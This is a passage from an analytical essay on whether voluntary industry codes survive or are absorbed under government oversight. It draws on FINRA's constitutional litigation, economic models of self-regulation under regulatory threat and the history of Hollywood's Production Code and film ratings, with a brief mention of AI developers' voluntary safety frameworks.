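# Whether voluntary industry codes persist or are absorbed under government oversight

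## Voluntary codes and what government oversight can do to them

A voluntary code is a set of rules that firms adopt without a legal duty to do so. A single company can write its own, but most codes that draw government attention are collective. A trade association drafts the rules, its members agree to follow them, and a private organisation funded by the members' fees, usually called a self-regulatory body, checks whether they do. Film ratings, toy safety standards and limits on television advertising all began this way in the United States. Officials left the film ratings in private hands, made the toy standard compulsory, and sued the broadcasters, who dropped their code to settle the case.

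Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made voluntary commitments, mainly in safety frameworks. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. It is unclear whether the commitments will last, because each company can rewrite its own framework and lawmakers have begun to turn parts of the commitments into legal duties.

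### Who writes a code, and why

Industry control of a code is a matter of degree. The American cosmetics trade association set up the Cosmetic Ingredient Review in 1976 to assess the safety of ingredients, with support from the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Federation of America. The association pays for the review, and its president chairs the seven-member steering committee. Its executive vice president for science and an industry scientist also sit on the committee, as do a dermatologist, a toxicologist and a consumer representative. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) nevertheless describes the review as independent of the industry.

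Firms have several reasons to accept voluntary rules. One is reputation, their own or the whole industry's. Another is sales, because a customer who recognises a quality mark may prefer the firm that displays it. The Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation* mentions both the boost to sales and the wish to "head off" government regulation.

Codes can also keep rivals out. A common standard may help a newcomer by showing it what customers expect, but a body that accredits firms can set its tests to suit the established ones. Minow and Minow (2023), in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, concede this even though they want more self-regulation; large companies, they write, may band together on rules that put smaller newcomers at a disadvantage. (Newton Minow had chaired the Federal Communications Commission,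 the American broadcasting and telephone regulator.)

Fear of regulation is probably the most common motive for voluntary codes. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, studied existing schemes for *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008) and found that most had arisen at least partly because firms expected the state to step in otherwise. *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, 2021) draws on a 1985 article by Ian Maitland to explain why good intentions alone so often fall short. A firm cannot know how strictly its competitors will read a shared obligation. If it reads the obligation strictly and they do not, it takes on a burden that they avoid. So every firm holds back, and the industry does less than each member would have been willing to do. Firms outside the code make this worse, because they contribute nothing and still benefit from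 the absence of a law. A credible prospect of government rules (a regulatory threat) gives firms a reason to do more, because holding back may now lead to something worse for everyone.

### Five outcomes and three questions

Ofcom distinguishes self-regulation, in which an industry runs a scheme without formal oversight, from co-regulation, in which a public authority usually keeps powers in reserve, and statutory regulation, in which public authorities define and enforce the rules. It adds that real schemes lie along a continuum. This is a fair description, but it is poorly suited to tracking one code over several decades, because two codes can sit at the same point on the continuum for different legal reasons.

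A voluntary code can have one of five outcomes. It may stay in private hands, or stay private while a regulator relies on it. A private body may run it under a legal designation, an act by which government names that body to carry out a public function. Public rules may replace it, or it may end without replacement. A code is "retained" if its rules and enforcement both remain private, and "absorbed" if either now rests on law, whether or not the private body survives.

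These outcomes differ in who can change the rules, who can punish a breach, and what happens to a firm that leaves. The first two criteria draw on Angela Campbell's *Self-Regulation and the Media* (1999), which divides regulation into making rules, bringing actions against violators, and deciding whether a violation has taken place. The third is included because a code isn't really voluntary if no firm can leave it without serious harm.

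In an invented example, a country's film distributors set up a Label Board and pay it a fee for each film. The Board marks films "all ages", "12" or "16", and a distributor that prints "12" on a film marked "16" pays the Board a fine. The government then takes an interest in the Board.

| Outcome | Who can change the rules? | Who can punish a breach? | What happens to a distributor that leaves? |
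|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | The Board | The Board, by fine or expulsion | It loses the label, and any cinemas that insist on one |
| Retained, and a regulator relies on it | The Board, at the risk that the regulator stops relying on it | The Board, with the regulator behind it in some cases | It loses a legal advantage or attracts closer scrutiny |
| Run by a designated private body | The Board, subject to a ministry's approval | The Board, using legal powers, with a right of appeal | It breaks the law if it releases a film without a label |
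| Replaced by public rules | Parliament or the ministry | Public inspectors and courts | Nothing changes, since the rules bind everyone |
| Ended | Nobody | Nobody, apart from general law | There is nothing to leave |

A code can remain voluntary under close official attention. British mobile phone operators published a code in January 2004 on young people's access to adult content, and a classification scheme followed a year later. Ofcom reviewed the arrangement in 2008, judged it effective, and left it alone. It reasoned that the operators' interests matched the public's and that the scheme covered every relevant supplier. An operator that left would have broken no law specific to the scheme, though it might well have faced questions from parents.

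Regulators rely on voluntary codes in more varied ways. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed rules against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile phone bill. The wireless industry's trade association then revised its own code to provide for free usage alerts from October 2011. According to the OECD, the commission put its proposal on hold, kept the right to revive it, and tracked compliance on a public website. The industry still wrote the code, but a company that ignored it now risked reviving a federal rule for all of its competitors as well. If an advertiser disregards the recommendations of the American advertising industry's review body, that body can refer the advertiser to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency.

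A safe harbour is a stronger form of reliance. It gives full or partial legal protection to a firm that follows a named code or passes a named audit. Suppose a statute punishes distributors who expose children to harmful films but exempts any film that carries a correct label from the Board. Membership remains voluntary, but a distributor that leaves must be ready to defend each film in court, so most would presumably stay.

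Official approval of a code does not by itself create a safe harbour. Under a Dutch data protection law of 1988, industry organisations could submit codes of conduct to a government body for approval. Minow and Minow point out that Dutch courts could still interpret the statute independently and rule against a firm that had followed an approved code. European Union law on online platforms puts pressure on firms that don't join a code. The think tank interface notes that a very large platform may decline a formally voluntary code without necessarily breaking the law, but must then explain how else it will meet its legal duties, and could face proceedings and fines.

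When a government designates a private body as a regulator, that body exercises public power. Ofcom consulted on contracting out the regulation of broadcast advertising to an industry body, and later handed enforcement of the television advertising code to the Advertising Standards Authority and its broadcast arm. *Governing the shadow of hierarchy* (Medzini, 2021) describes how public authorities in European data protection accredit private bodies to monitor codes of conduct and check firms against certification schemes.

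Co-regulation is the broader term for any arrangement in which a private body applies rules and a public authority approves, supervises or backs them. It covers designated bodies and many codes on which regulators merely rely. The European Union's broadcasting directive, in *Chapter II General Provisions for Audiovisual Media Services*, requires member states to encourage both self-regulation and co-regulation. The codes must have broad acceptance among the main stakeholders, clear objectives, independent monitoring, and effective enforcement with proportionate sanctions, so an industry that met all these conditions would have built something close to a regulator.

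Minow and Minow offer the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which licenses and audits American securities dealers, as an example of *voluntary* self-regulation. They also report that a federal agency can review the Authority's disciplinary proceedings and propose changes to its rules. Despite the voluntary label, the Authority belongs with the designated bodies on the three questions.

Governments tend to replace a voluntary code after it has visibly failed. In the early 1990s, American companies sold information and entertainment through telephone numbers that charged by the call, and tens of thousands of people were billed for services they had thought were free. Two industry associations, both opposed to government regulation, drew up a plan to disclose all charges and ban misleading advertising. Some telephone companies blocked the numbers on request. The OECD, relying on information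 from the Federal Trade Commission, reports that these efforts did too little, and in 1992 Congress ordered the commission to write binding rules. Binding rules with civil penalties also followed the failure of a voluntary list that let consumers opt out of telemarketing calls. The Direct Marketing Association had run the list since 1985 but could discipline only its own members, and the worst callers did not have to join.

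Sometimes a government adopts the industry's own text as the public rule. In incorporation by reference, a law adopts a private standard by naming it instead of restating it. The American toy industry's association wrote a safety standard in 1976, the private standards organisation ASTM International took it over, and by 2012 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had made it mandatory. An ASTM committee, whose members include industry, consumer organisations, doctors and the commission's own staff, still revises it.

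Much then depends on how the requirement is drafted. If a ministry requires films to carry a label under the Board's 2020 criteria, the Board's later revisions bind nobody, but if it requires a label under whatever criteria are current, the Board in effect makes law whenever it revises them.

A code can also end for reasons largely unrelated to whether it worked. The National Association of Broadcasters rescinded its code to settle a federal antitrust suit over its limits on advertising time, and some stations then ran advertisements the code would have barred. The Label Board could end the same way if a competition authority decided that cinemas' refusal to show unlabelled films amounted to a boycott.

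### Co-option in both directions

A private body is co-opted when it keeps its name and staff while the state sets its aims or uses its decisions. This can be hard to see from outside. The ministry might leave the Board's logo, offices and examiners in place but instruct it to rate violence more strictly. Cinema-goers would see the same label and would discover the co-option only by finding out who can change the rules.

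Industries can also capture the government's role by writing the law that replaces their code. The OECD lists a better chance to shape coming legislation as one benefit of having a scheme. Cusumano and colleagues describe the same motive in a case without a code. In 2020, the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter accepted that Congress should amend the statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts, because they expected it to change and preferred to influence the changes.

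Whether this is bad depends on the case. Toy makers know how toys break, and a standard drafted without them would likely be worse. But a few dominant firms can use their role in drafting to protect products they already sell. An industry whose code is absorbed may therefore have obtained its preferred rules, with public inspectors to impose them on competitors who never agreed to them.

### Survival and effect

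An organisation, its rules and its effect on conduct can each last without the others. The broadcasters' association carried on after it gave up its code. Rules can also outlast the body that administered them. Britain's Office of Fair Trading ran a scheme for approving consumer codes for many years. In 2013 this oversight moved out of government when the office passed the scheme to a professional association of trading standards officers, which tightened the criteria.

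A voluntary code can have a healthy organisation behind it and well-known rules but little effect. Chemical companies launched Responsible Care, an industry-wide safety programme, in the 1980s, but Cusumano and colleagues cite studies that found it mostly failed to deliver substantial environmental improvement. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and a government survey of consumers the following year found that lenders were not fully complying with them.

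Evidence that voluntary codes work also needs more care than evidence that they survive, which anyone can check. Minow and Minow write of impressive compliance rates, but one of their sources is a food advertising programme's annual report, published by the organisation that runs the programme. The Federal Trade Commission separately credited that programme with "major strides", but asked for more. The OECD's 23 case studies come from governments, businesses and other interested parties, mostly without independent evaluation, and they leave out areas where self-regulation had not worked. The OECD's list of benefits therefore shows only what self-regulation can achieve.

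Even an accurate compliance rate measures firms against rules they wrote themselves. Every film in the invented country could carry the correct label while twelve-year-olds still bought tickets to films marked "16". Campbell looked at self-regulation in broadcasting, children's advertising, news, alcohol advertising, comic books, films and video games, and concluded that it rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though it had sometimes been a useful supplement to government regulation.

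## American securities dealers and the theory of self-regulation under threat

American securities dealers choose some of the board members of the body that regulates them, and their fees pay for most of its work. A federal agency has supervised this arrangement since 1938, and since 1983 dealers have had little choice about joining. Economists have used the industry to model how a private regulator behaves when it expects the government to step in.

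### From private clubs to FINRA

Brokers in Philadelphia founded a stock exchange in 1790, and two years later 24 New York stockbrokers signed the agreement from which the New York Stock Exchange grew. The exchanges disciplined their own members with little or no official oversight. Well into the twentieth century, courts treated them much like private clubs, which could suspend or expel a member for breaking rules he had agreed to. This history comes from *Brief in Opposition* (2025), which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) filed at the Supreme Court to defend its own powers. It is one party's account and plays up the continuity of self-regulation.

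The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 put the exchanges under a new federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Maloney Act of 1938 then let associations of dealers register with the SEC and police their members under its supervision. In a report that year, senators justified this arrangement by arguing that supervising every dealer directly would require a "pronounced expansion" of the SEC and bring the "evils of bureaucracy." In 1939 the SEC approved the first such association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which grew out of a trade group founded in 1912.

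Registration changed the association's purpose by requiring it to enforce federal securities law as well as its own rules, against both member firms and people associated with them. Its rules had to aim at preventing fraud and protecting investors, and it had to submit rule changes to the SEC.

For several decades a dealer could operate without joining an association and be regulated directly by the SEC, under what became known as the "SEC only" programme. In 1983 Congress required these dealers to join one unless the SEC exempted them. A House committee reasoned that the SEC would need many more staff and much more money to match the NASD's supervision. Since the NASD was the only association, a dealer that left it would normally have had to leave the business.

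In 2007 the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange combined their regulatory and enforcement work to form FINRA. It is a private, not-for-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 registered representatives. Members' fees and fines fund it entirely, and the government selects none of its board members.

The SEC can nevertheless overrule FINRA on nearly everything it does. It reviews the rules that FINRA proposes and approves those consistent with the Exchange Act. It can also add to or delete existing rules, and it examines whether FINRA disciplines its members properly and follows fair procedures. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals. FINRA's staff still open the investigations, bring the charges and run the first hearings, so the SEC often sees a case only after FINRA has decided it.

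The dealers' code has therefore been absorbed under government oversight, although private employees run it. *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (Van Koten, 2021) cites two authors who think the SEC's oversight has become so strict and invasive that FINRA is now bureaucratic and inflexible. The litigants now challenging FINRA in court complain instead that the SEC supervises it too little.

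### The constitutional challenges

The challengers rely mainly on two constitutional arguments. The private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving governmental power to a private body unless a public authority closely supervises its use. Article II of the Constitution requires that people who wield substantial executive power be properly appointed and answer to the president. *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, describes the first doctrine as one that scholars and courts considered dead, but suggests that a challenge by a Salt Lake City broker-dealer could revive it.

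FINRA filed a complaint against that firm, Alpine Securities, in 2019. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds, traded without authority and charged unfair prices. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, the panel permanently barred the firm and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the misconduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA and, in October 2022, sued. In April 2023 FINRA opened an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine. FINRA had concluded that the firm violated the panel's order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

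The federal appeals court in Washington granted Alpine an emergency injunction in July 2023 and a narrower victory in November 2024, when it held that FINRA could not expel a member through an expedited proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because this would probably violate the private nondelegation doctrine. The court let the proceeding continue. Judge Walker, dissenting in part, would have gone further. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* quotes his objection that the SEC does not control FINRA's "investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications". FINRA amended its rules so that an expedited expulsion takes effect only after SEC review.

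Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further, and the Court refused on 2 June 2025. The Trump administration had also opposed Alpine's petition, arguing that it was the wrong case for deciding the Article II question. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers* took this to imply that the administration was waiting for a better case, though that is a guess about motive.

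The remaining questions went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the whole suit on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports her view that the firms would have to bring the eighth, which claimed a right to a jury trial, directly in an appeals court. She held that FINRA is private, so its staff are not officers of the United States, and that it remains subordinate to the SEC, which can change its rules and reverse its decisions. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports one of Alpine's lawyers as saying the firm would appeal.

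Howell's reasoning relies heavily on the SEC's power of review. Dochtor Kennedy, who represents brokers in other challenges, told Financial Planning that this review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled under procedures less generous than a court's. Kennedy has an interest in the outcome, but his complaint is serious, because a right of appeal protects a broker much less if the evidence he needed never entered the record.

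Other cases also challenge FINRA's authority. In *Smith v. SEC*, decided on 16 June 2026, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee upheld FINRA's jurisdiction over Eric Smith, who had never registered with it. Smith controlled a company whose subsidiary was a FINRA member, and the Exchange Act extends FINRA's jurisdiction to persons associated with a member. FINRA had found that four investors put $130,000 into bonds he sold with false or misleading statements. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the majority also said Smith "may well have been entitled" to a jury, but did not decide the point because he had not raised it before the SEC. In July the same court declined a full rehearing in what appears to be his case. Bantz's *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (2026)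 describes it as a challenge by the owner of a financial consulting company.

Two further appeals were pending in July 2026. Frank Black, a North Carolina dealer, spent ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC over sanctions of a little more than $70,000. The New Civil Liberties Alliance supports him, and argues in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that FINRA must either obey the Constitution as a government body or accept much closer supervision as a private one. In the Washington case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief on behalf of William Kielczewski, who wants the appeals court to set aside an SEC order. On 19 October, Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026) reported a new petition to the Supreme Court against FINRA's in-house fines. The broker who brought it says that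 putting his constitutional arguments to the SEC first, the step Smith had missed, would have been futile.

None of this is likely to give dealers back a voluntary code. If the courts decide that FINRA is part of the government, the government will have to appoint its officers. If they decide that it is private but poorly supervised, the SEC will have to take a larger part in its investigations. Alpine's one success so far has had the second effect, because it gave the SEC a role in a decision that FINRA used to make alone.

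### Why an industry body investigates too little

Congress preferred the NASD to direct regulation partly because the same work would have cost the SEC more. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, build a model around this cost difference to examine how hard an industry body will look for fraud among its owners.

A client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment but can't see whether it turns out well or badly. The agent can therefore report a bad result after a good one and keep the difference. To deter this, the client can promise a success fee whenever the agent reports a good result, or somebody can investigate bad reports and punish agents who lied. Punishment costs the client less, but it only works if investigations are reasonably likely.

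The industry body announces the chance of an investigation in advance, choosing the one that is best for its members as a group. Each client then works out the smallest fee that gives a member reason to be honest, and decides whether to invest or take the money elsewhere. When investigations are rare, lying is tempting and the fee has to be large. The body can therefore raise its members' incomes by investigating less, even though they compete with one another and never agree on a price. Clients limit how far it can do this, because those with good alternatives leave once fees get too high.

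Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a laboratory game. In their Baseline version, an investment yields 200 with 25% probability and 20 otherwise, so a lying agent can keep 180. The value of clients' alternatives is uniformly distributed between 5 and 105. An investigation costs the self-regulatory body 10, which clients cover through an upfront charge.

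Agents dislike risk, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of the money they receive. If an agent who is caught keeps nothing, the smallest fee that keeps him honest is 180 × (1 − p)², where p is the chance of investigation. The table below shows the results when the government does nothing. The two payoff columns are Van Koten and Ortmann's, and the other figures follow from their parameters.

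| Chance that the body investigates | Fee needed for honesty | Client's expected profit | Share of clients who invest | Payoff to the body | Payoff to the government (clients' total gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

With no investigation, the fee has to match everything the agent could steal, and few clients invest. At an investigation rate of 32%, the fee falls by more than half, but the number of clients more than doubles, so the agents gain. At 67%, half of the clients invest, but the fee is so small that the agents earn only 11, compared with 17 at 32%. Left to itself, the body therefore chooses 32%, although clients would gain almost twice as much at 67%.

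### What changes when the government moves last

DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that cares about clients. It sees the chance of investigation the body has chosen and can then add investigations of its own. It does not repeat the body's work, so the two chances add up. But it knows less about the industry, and in the Baseline game each of its investigations costs 40, four times what the body pays. Clients bear this cost too.

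Let s be the chance that the body investigates, g the chance that the government does, and p the sum of the two. The Baseline numbers give each client an expected profit of

65 − 45(1 − p)² − 7.5s − 30g

The investment is worth 65 on average. The second term is the expected success fee, and the last two are the charges for investigations, which happen only after bad reports and so in at most three quarters of cases. As the government investigates more, the expected fee falls at a rate of 90(1 − p) while the charge rises at a rate of 30. These rates are equal when p is two thirds, so the government will top up the total to about 67% from wherever the body has stopped.

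This takes away the body's reason for doing little. Whatever it chooses, the chance of investigation will be 67% and fees will be low, but it still decides who investigates. If it leaves the work to the government, clients pay four times as much for it and fewer of them invest, which also hurts the agents. Its best choice is to investigate at the full 67% rate itself, which leaves the government no reason to act. This is why DeMarzo and colleagues find that a threatened body enforces "just enough" to keep the government out.

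Van Koten and Ortmann's participants could choose from only three levels. The first number in each cell is the body's payoff and the second is the government's.

| The body's choice | Government adds nothing | Government adds 32% | Government adds 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| 32% | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 67% | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

A sensible self-regulatory body first works out how the government would respond to each of its choices. If the body does nothing, the government adds 67%, which gives the government its highest payoff in that row, 6, and the body receives 8. If the body chooses 32%, the government adds another 32% and the body receives 10. If it chooses 67%, the government adds nothing and the body receives 11. The body therefore chooses 67%, and the government opens no investigations. But this is only one point better than the body's next-best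 choice, so it might choose differently if the government were slightly clumsier or the industry could talk it round.

The Alternative version of the game shows how this can happen. A good result now has a probability of 50%, and the three levels of investigation are nothing, 37% and 89%. A body that chooses 89% still keeps the government out, but it earns only 15. If it chooses 37%, the government's best reply is another 37%, and the body earns 31. Both therefore investigate, and the body leaves part of the policing to the government, for which clients pay a higher price.

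Van Koten and Ortmann regard this as a side effect of offering so few choices. A government free to pick any level would add 52%, bringing the total to 89% and cutting the body's payoff to 13, less than the 15 it could have got by doing everything itself. They are right about the theory, but real governments also tend to choose among a few coarse options, such as a small inspection programme, a full statute or nothing at all. An industry that expects the small programme may reasonably leave some of the work to the government.

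### The game in a laboratory

Van Koten and Ortmann ran the experiment in December 2011 at the University of Economics in Prague, with 168 participants in seven sessions. Half played the industry body and half the government, keeping the same role throughout. Each participant played ten rounds, each time with a randomly chosen partner from the same group of six. The industry body moved first, and the government saw that move before responding. The instructions used neutral words so that opinions about regulators would not affect the choices. Participants earned the equivalent of about €14 on average. Nobody played the clients or the agents, and the payoffs assumed that they would respond as the model predicts.

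At first, fewer than half of the pairs typically played the predicted combination. In the last few rounds 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% expected if both players in the three-option game had chosen at random. Those playing the government gave the best reply more than 90% of the time by the last two rounds. The difficulty lay with those playing the body, who moved first and had to anticipate that reply. Between 50% and 90% of them chose correctly by the end, depending on the version.

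Van Koten and Ortmann's conclusion that the experiment bears out the model's predictions seems too generous. The participants had the payoff tables in front of them, so the experiment tested whether people can reason backwards through a small game, and many could not do so reliably even after ten rounds. Van Koten and Ortmann reply that the tables capture how the parties would see the situation anyway. Perhaps they do, but a real industry has to guess what its government wants and what a law would cost. Play also settled fastest in the Alternative version, where the model predicted that *both* sides would investigate. That result is evidence that participants could reason through the game, but it does not show that a threat makes public enforcement unnecessary.

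Professional trade bodies might do better than individuals in a laboratory, since they have staff and lawyers and play the game for years. Van Koten and Ortmann similarly note that teams tend to play closer to standard theory.

### Free riders, lobbying and broken promises

FINRA can discipline any dealer, but many industries have no such body. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) asks whether firms can hold off regulation without one. Two firms compete for an investor's money, and each decides how accurate its public reports will be, from no better than chance to fully revealing. The investor would prefer the firms to a safe asset even if she knew nothing about them, so an accurate report may do a firm more harm than good, because it could reveal bad news and send her elsewhere. The regulator observes both firms' decisions and can then impose a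 minimum standard, at some cost.

Under this threat firms disclose more, usually just enough that regulation would not be worth its cost. Two firms can do this with equally informative reports when regulation is expensive, but when it is cheaper, one often has to disclose much more than the other. The firm that discloses less is then better off, so each may hold back in the hope that its rival will disclose more. Suijs and Wielhouwer think this free-riding helps explain why self-regulation fails, an explanation close to Maitland's.

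More encouragingly, the same result suggests that a code may not need every firm. Suijs and Wielhouwer suggest that it can be enough for several firms, "preferably the market leaders", to sign up. This goes somewhat beyond their mathematical model, which has two identical firms and no leader. It is plausible where a few companies do most of the business and are the ones the public worries about, but less so where the smallest firms cause the most harm, as with the telemarketers who never joined the Direct Marketing Association.

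They also find that the threat of regulation can leave investors better off than regulation itself. For investments of low or medium risk, one firm may choose full disclosure, which is more than it needs to deter the regulator, and nobody has to pay for a regulatory scheme.

The real-world examples are mixed. Under pressure from the SEC, American firms disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, but still too little, and further rules followed in 1996. Harvey Pitt, a former head of the SEC, warned hedge funds in 2007 that regulation was coming and that they could still write it themselves. They did not do enough, and both the United States and the European Union later legislated. But the financial crisis came in between, so it is hard to know whether free-riding was to blame.

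Forestalling a law can also save the money that both sides would have spent fighting over it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), which studies firms that jointly cut pollution to avoid environmental legislation. Suijs and Wielhouwer explain that self-regulation can be better for society in that model because nobody bears the cost of influencing policy. If firms clean up enough, consumers have less reason to organise and the industry has less need to lobby. Like DeMarzo and colleagues' model, this one gives firms a reason to stop once the threat has receded, even if they have not reached the level of control that would be best for the public.

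An industry's own investigations can even make clients worse off. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, consider clients who stop dealing with an agent after a run of bad results. This penalty is crude, since the agent may only have been unlucky, but it requires no investigation. When an industry body offers more accurate investigations, they can displace the cruder penalty in a way that benefits agents and harms clients. A new code may therefore replace some existing discipline, and its critics should ask how customers penalized agents before it was introduced.

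These results depend on the basic model's assumption that the body sets its chance of investigation first and cannot change it later. If it could, then once the government had stood down, the body would do better to cut that chance from 67% to 32%, which would raise its payoff from 11 to 17 in the Baseline table. A government that foresees this won't stand down. If both sides choose at the same time, the only stable outcome, where neither would gain by changing its own choice, is that the body never investigates and the government investigates with a 67% chance. The body then gets 8 and the government 6, compared with 11 and 13 under a binding promise.

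Van Koten analyses simultaneous games of this kind and concludes that a self-regulatory body that cannot commit itself may need government oversight of both its members and the body itself. He gives the example of FINRA, which the SEC supervises while also overseeing brokers directly. The SEC's control over rule changes makes it harder for FINRA to weaken its standards quietly once attention has moved elsewhere. A purely voluntary body has no comparable way to commit itself, although it can publish its enforcement figures so that outsiders can complain when they fall.

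### Predictions, and the government they assume

Under the models, a code should tighten when government action becomes a credible prospect, and stop tightening at about the point where a law is no longer worth its cost. Testing this depends heavily on timing. Suijs and Wielhouwer point out that scholars have read American firms' voluntary disclosures before the 1934 Act either as proof that the market already worked or as an attempt to avert the Act. A high standard of conduct fits either reading. A standard that rose soon after a threat appeared, and rose most among the threatened firms, would be much better evidence for the second.

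A code should also loosen when the threat of a law fades. This prediction is weaker, because the models describe a single round of choices and so compare a body under threat with one left alone, rather than following one body over time. Real organisations also have staff, habits and reputations that could keep a standard in place for years. Still, a code that stayed strict for decades after any prospect of a law had gone would count against the theory, or at least mean that something other than the threat was keeping it strict.

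Finally, a code should fail if firms can easily leave it. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the industry body has power over every agent, so a cheat cannot escape the penalty by resigning. Where firms can resign, they can free-ride on those that stay, unless customers notice and punish those that leave. Congress removed this problem for securities dealers in 1983. We can learn little from FINRA about whether a voluntary code would survive, because dealers have generally been unable to leave it and keep trading since it was founded.

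All three predictions assume that the government is able and willing to act. In the models, it sees exactly how much the industry is doing, knows what the industry's clients need, and steps in whenever intervention would help those clients. A real government may lack the staff to notice a problem or the votes to pass a law, and the industry may have persuaded it that there is no problem.

Van Koten and Ortmann do not model a doubtful threat, but the Baseline table allows a rough calculation. Suppose the government will respond as predicted with some probability and otherwise do nothing. A body that investigates at 67% earns 11 either way, while one that investigates at 32% earns 10 if the government responds and 17 if it does not. The higher rate earns more on average only if the probability of a response is above six sevenths, or about 86%. The exact figure depends on invented payoffs and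 on there being only three choices, but an industry can start to discount a threat without thinking it empty. Sometimes a lasting legal obstacle makes the threat doubtful, as with the court rulings that limit how far American lawmakers can write film ratings into law.

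## American film and video game ratings: industry codes that stayed private

When Hollywood adopted its first detailed code in 1930, any American state could lawfully censor a film before audiences saw it. By 1968, when age ratings replaced that code, the courts had removed most of this power. The ratings have nevertheless lasted for more than half a century, and cinemas apply them although no law requires it. Video game ratings date from 1994 and began under a much more direct threat of regulation, which the Supreme Court largely removed in 2011.

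### The Production Code

Chicago began licensing films in 1907, and several states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio and Kansas, set up boards of censors over the next decade. A distributor challenged Ohio's board and lost in *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), where the Supreme Court held that showing films was a business run for profit and not covered by guarantees of free speech. A studio might then have to cut the same film differently for each board and pay each one to inspect it.

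Calls for a federal law grew after a series of Hollywood scandals, above all the trials of the comedian Roscoe Arbuckle over the death of an actress. In 1922 the studios formed a trade association, which later became the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), and hired Will Hays, a former chair of the Republican National Committee, to run it. Hays blacklisted actors who had even minor police records. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Film and the First Amendment*, his public relations division stopped the national movement for a federal law.

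The association adopted the Production Code in 1930. Its drafters, a Jesuit priest and a Catholic publisher of trade papers, wanted no film to create sympathy for crime or sin, and they added long lists of things not to show. For four years the studios ignored the code when it suited them. A producer who disliked a ruling could appeal to a panel of other producers, who had reason to be lenient because they might later bring appeals of their own.

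In 1934, Catholic bishops organised the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from films it condemned. The studios responded by giving the Code an enforcement office under Joseph Breen. They agreed not to release any film without the office's seal, with a $25,000 fine for violations. A film without a seal also faced a more serious commercial penalty, because the largest studios owned many of the big-city cinemas where new films earned most of their money, and those cinemas refused to show it.

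Two Supreme Court decisions undid the arrangement. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Court found that the studios had broken antitrust law, and they had to sell their cinemas, whose new owners could book any films they liked. In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952), the Court held that New York could not ban an Italian film, *The Miracle*, as "sacrilegious". Macmillan's *The Movie Industry Regulates Itself* describes this as giving films the same constitutional protection as books and newspapers. That slightly overstates the ruling, which left open whether a state could license films under a narrower rule. Maryland continued to censor films until 1981.

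The first decision made it easier to defy the Code, and the second made defiance less likely to provoke a censor. In 1953 United Artists released a mild sex comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, without a seal and made a profit. Other producers followed, and the association loosened the Code several times before giving it up. This fits the economists' prediction that a code fails once firms can easily leave it, though changing public taste must also have contributed.

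### Age ratings and the courts

In April 1968 the Supreme Court decided two cases that gave the film industry reason to act quickly. In one, it let states keep sexual material from minors even where adults had a right to buy it. In the other, *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, it struck down a city ordinance by eight votes to one. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the ordinance let a Dallas board classify a film as "not suitable for young persons" if members thought it likely to encourage crime, delinquency or sexual promiscuity. The Court found this standard too vague for both the industry and the board, so a better-drafted ordinance might have survived.

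The MPAA introduced its own age ratings that November. The categories have changed since, and the main ones are now G (for general audiences), PG, PG-13, R and NC-17. Nobody under 17 should enter an R-rated film without a parent or guardian, and NC-17 excludes minors altogether. The association added PG-13 in 1984, after complaints about violence in PG films such as *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*.

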